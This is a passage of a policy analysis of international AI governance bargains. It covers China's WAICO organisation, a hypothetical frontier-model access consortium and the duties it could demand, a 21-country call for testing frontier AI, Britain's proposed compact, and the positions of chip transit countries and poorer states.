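WAICO was still not in force in early November. The agreement needs three ratifications, so WAICO could begin work with only three full members. China ratified it first, through the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), adopted on 6 November. With three members, at least two would have to agree to take a decision, not one alone as Magliveras fears, because a meeting needs two members present and decisions need a two-thirds majority.

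Asia Times says WAICO has made real progress in moving from proposal to signed agreement, but that the harder test is whether the training places, cooperation centres and technology transfers arrive on the promised scale. CEIAS, a European think tank that studies Asia, calls China's bid for leadership in AI governance "more aspirational than impactful" so far.

Joining the organisation may also commit members to more than their formal duties. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in India's World, thinks Beijing hopes to win support for its "state-centric" vision of technology governance. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, leaves open whether members will end up adopting standards led by China. A country that trains its engineers on Chinese systems and writes its technical rules to match may find it expensive to change supplier in ten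 years, which could keep it committed without any inspections.

### How a rival offer limits what a consortium can ask

Suppose access to a consortium's models is worth *B* a year to a country, and the best alternative outside the consortium is worth *O*. The country gains by joining only if the burden of its duties is less than *B* − *O*.

For the country of ten million, let *B* be $16 million. The reporting law costs $1 million a year, hosting inspectors costs $3 million, and stopping the resale of chips costs $5 million in salaries and lost trade. All three together cost $9 million.

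| Best alternative | Its yearly value to the country | Upper limit on the cost of duties | What the country would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free open-weight model | $6 million | $10 million | All three duties |
| The same model, with free Chinese engineers and servers | $10 million | $6 million | The reporting law and inspectors |
| A near-frontier hosted model with no conditions | $14 million | $2 million | The reporting law |

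In the second case, the consortium could still get all three duties by adding more than $3 million a year in benefits, but other countries would then ask for the same. Dropping the duty on chip resales would be cheaper, but that duty may matter most for non-proliferation.

A better alternative also weakens the threat of suspension, because a suspended member loses less. China's offer has these effects only where it replaces what the consortium provides. A government can send its civil servants on a course in Shanghai and still use an American model when they get home. It benefits from the course whether or not it joins the consortium, so the course doesn't make it less willing to accept conditions in return for access.

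Joining would be less attractive if members had to choose between the consortium and other technology partners. A country that agreed to avoid Huawei, for instance, could lose its Chinese equipment and engineers, and would weigh that loss when deciding whether to join. The consortium would then find it harder to ask for inspections as well. It would do better to forbid only specific dangers, such as running its models on servers that a non-member controls.

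Governments are already taking both offers where they can. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement three weeks after American officials announced plans for the joint economic zone there. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said he appreciated China's leadership, according to Xinhua.

For now, China can compete better on ordinary uses of AI than at the frontier. Chinese officials present the country's low-cost, open-source models as a public good, and such a model would serve a tax office well. An electricity company would still prefer the strongest system for cyber defence. Huawei also makes too few chips to serve many foreign customers. A consortium can therefore ask for more in return for frontier cyber defence than for a general chatbot. That difference could shrink quickly if China released a model near the frontier.

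Any country can download these open models without joining WAICO, so the organisation couldn't withhold them from a member that broke a rule. If China later wanted to add serious duties for members, it would have to offer another benefit in return, such as chips or hosted models.

A consortium could attract members by making access more reliable instead of lowering its demands. After the June order, a finance minister might value four months' notice and an independent hearing more than another $3 million of model access. Providing notice and hearings would cost the consortium little money, but Washington would have to give up some discretion.

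### Middle powers

Germany, Canada, Australia and similar countries could gain dependable access to models they can't build, and some protection from a sudden cutoff. They would give up part of their freedom to regulate and perhaps some of their plans for national AI. Most of them would lose little by accepting a limit on the largest training runs, since they don't have the chips to exceed it.

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control over frontier AI in a joint statement that the Dutch government published. The signatories included Friedrich Merz of Germany, Carney of Canada, and the prime ministers of Norway, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, reports what they asked for:

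- Companies should have to test a model before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess it.
- Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN members should consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

As Stanciuc describes it, the statement doesn't call for shared access to frontier models. The closest it comes is a request that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, which would help a government judge a model but not use one. The leaders also want to avoid deepening the divide between nations over who benefits from AI, but they don't propose a way to share those benefits.

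The September statement's signatories want strict duties and offer nothing in return, whereas WAICO promises help and asks for little. Those duties would fall mostly on companies based elsewhere, because the United States and China did not sign. Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign either.

The signatories do have some influence over those companies, because they could refuse to let untested models onto their markets. The European Union is a large market, and a developer might accept outside testing to keep it. But if the developer refused, the signatories' own hospitals and businesses would lose the model. The signatories would be more convincing if they also offered the supplier something it wanted. The Netherlands, for instance, could offer a steady supply of its chip-making machines.

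The body the signatories propose could also help an access bargain set up by others. A consortium needs someone other than the supplier to judge whether a member should lose its access, and an international body that already verified compliance with safety standards could advise on that decision. But so far the signatories have only asked UN members to consider creating the body.

Britain is pursuing a separate agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global deal on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office,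 November 2026).

Shared access isn't one of those four subjects. Negotiators could perhaps bring it in under "beneficial use", and they may need to, because Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa belong to both the G20 and WAICO and will want to know what they would get from a compact about human oversight. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, December 2026). Britain may therefore be asking other governments for commitments before it has put them into its own law.

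### Countries that chips pass through

A consortium should especially want to recruit countries where chips are traded, because these countries can do a lot for non-proliferation and want something that the suppliers control.

Malaysia is the clearest case of a state that would accept. It needs American licences for advanced chips because of its record on smuggling, and it was a founding member of WAICO. A consortium could offer to replace the licence requirement with quick approval for buyers in Malaysia if customs officers opened shipments and data centres accepted spot checks. Honest Malaysian companies would benefit immediately, and Washington could restore the requirement if inspections stopped.

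Indonesia and Brazil are in a similar position, because both belong to WAICO and need American licences. They would probably refuse a bargain that required them to leave WAICO. They might accept one about chip records, which would reduce their trade somewhat but wouldn't force them to take sides. This is plausible because the United Arab Emirates has already offered to accept similar checks.

Accepting the bargain would mean lost business for a state's traders and ports, and those traders may have friends in government. The offer would have to be worth more to the country as a whole than smuggling is to the people who profit from it. It would also have to hold if Washington's attitude changed.

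### Poorer states

Governments in poorer countries mostly want AI they can put to practical use soon. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) finds that officials from Nairobi to Jakarta increasingly treat AI as a practical tool for development, public services and economic competitiveness. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) links India's AI Impact Summit in February with calls to democratise AI resources, make access more equitable and reduce digital divides within and between countries.

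Hosted access at a low price would meet part of this demand, although accounts alone would mostly help the capital city. In return, a government with no AI industry could accept a training limit without losing anything. A working customs office is a much bigger request, since it needs trained staff and steady salaries.

Poorer states also want to help decide what counts as safe. Philip Thigo, a Kenyan ambassador, pointed to the "structural exclusion" of Global South countries from conversations about AI safety, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*. He wants safety to cover environmental harm and bias as well. Most of the bargains would impose duties aimed at biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A Kenyan minister could reasonably ask why Kenya should take on these duties when a model that gives bad medical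 advice in Swahili could still pass every test.

Not everyone who speaks for these countries wants faster access. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Centre on AI Governance, told a reporter at the Indian summit, "I don't see why the technology can't slow down" (Devex, *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*). Offering only more AI would not address her concern, but a consortium might do so by also giving its members a say over the pace of development.

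Earlier bargains give poorer governments good reason to be cautious. The IAEA's aid was small despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise to share peaceful nuclear technology, and most rich countries have missed the UN's target for foreign aid. Such governments will want AI accounts and training before allowing inspections, while the supplier will want inspections first.

A government can join WAICO without having to show that membership will bring a specific benefit. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) reports that, according to Ethiopia's ministry of innovation, joining reflected the country's "growing commitment" to AI, digital transformation and international technology cooperation. The reported reasons didn't include a specific benefit, but Ethiopia was promising little beyond its dues and can leave after a year's notice if the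 benefits never come.

A consortium that wants inspections from the same government will have to give it something first. It could open accounts for a few hospitals when the government signs, pay for the customs training, and wait until the officers are at work before asking for results. If the government then did nothing, the consortium would have lost a year of hosted access for those hospitals and the cost of the training, a small loss for learning whether the government would follow through.
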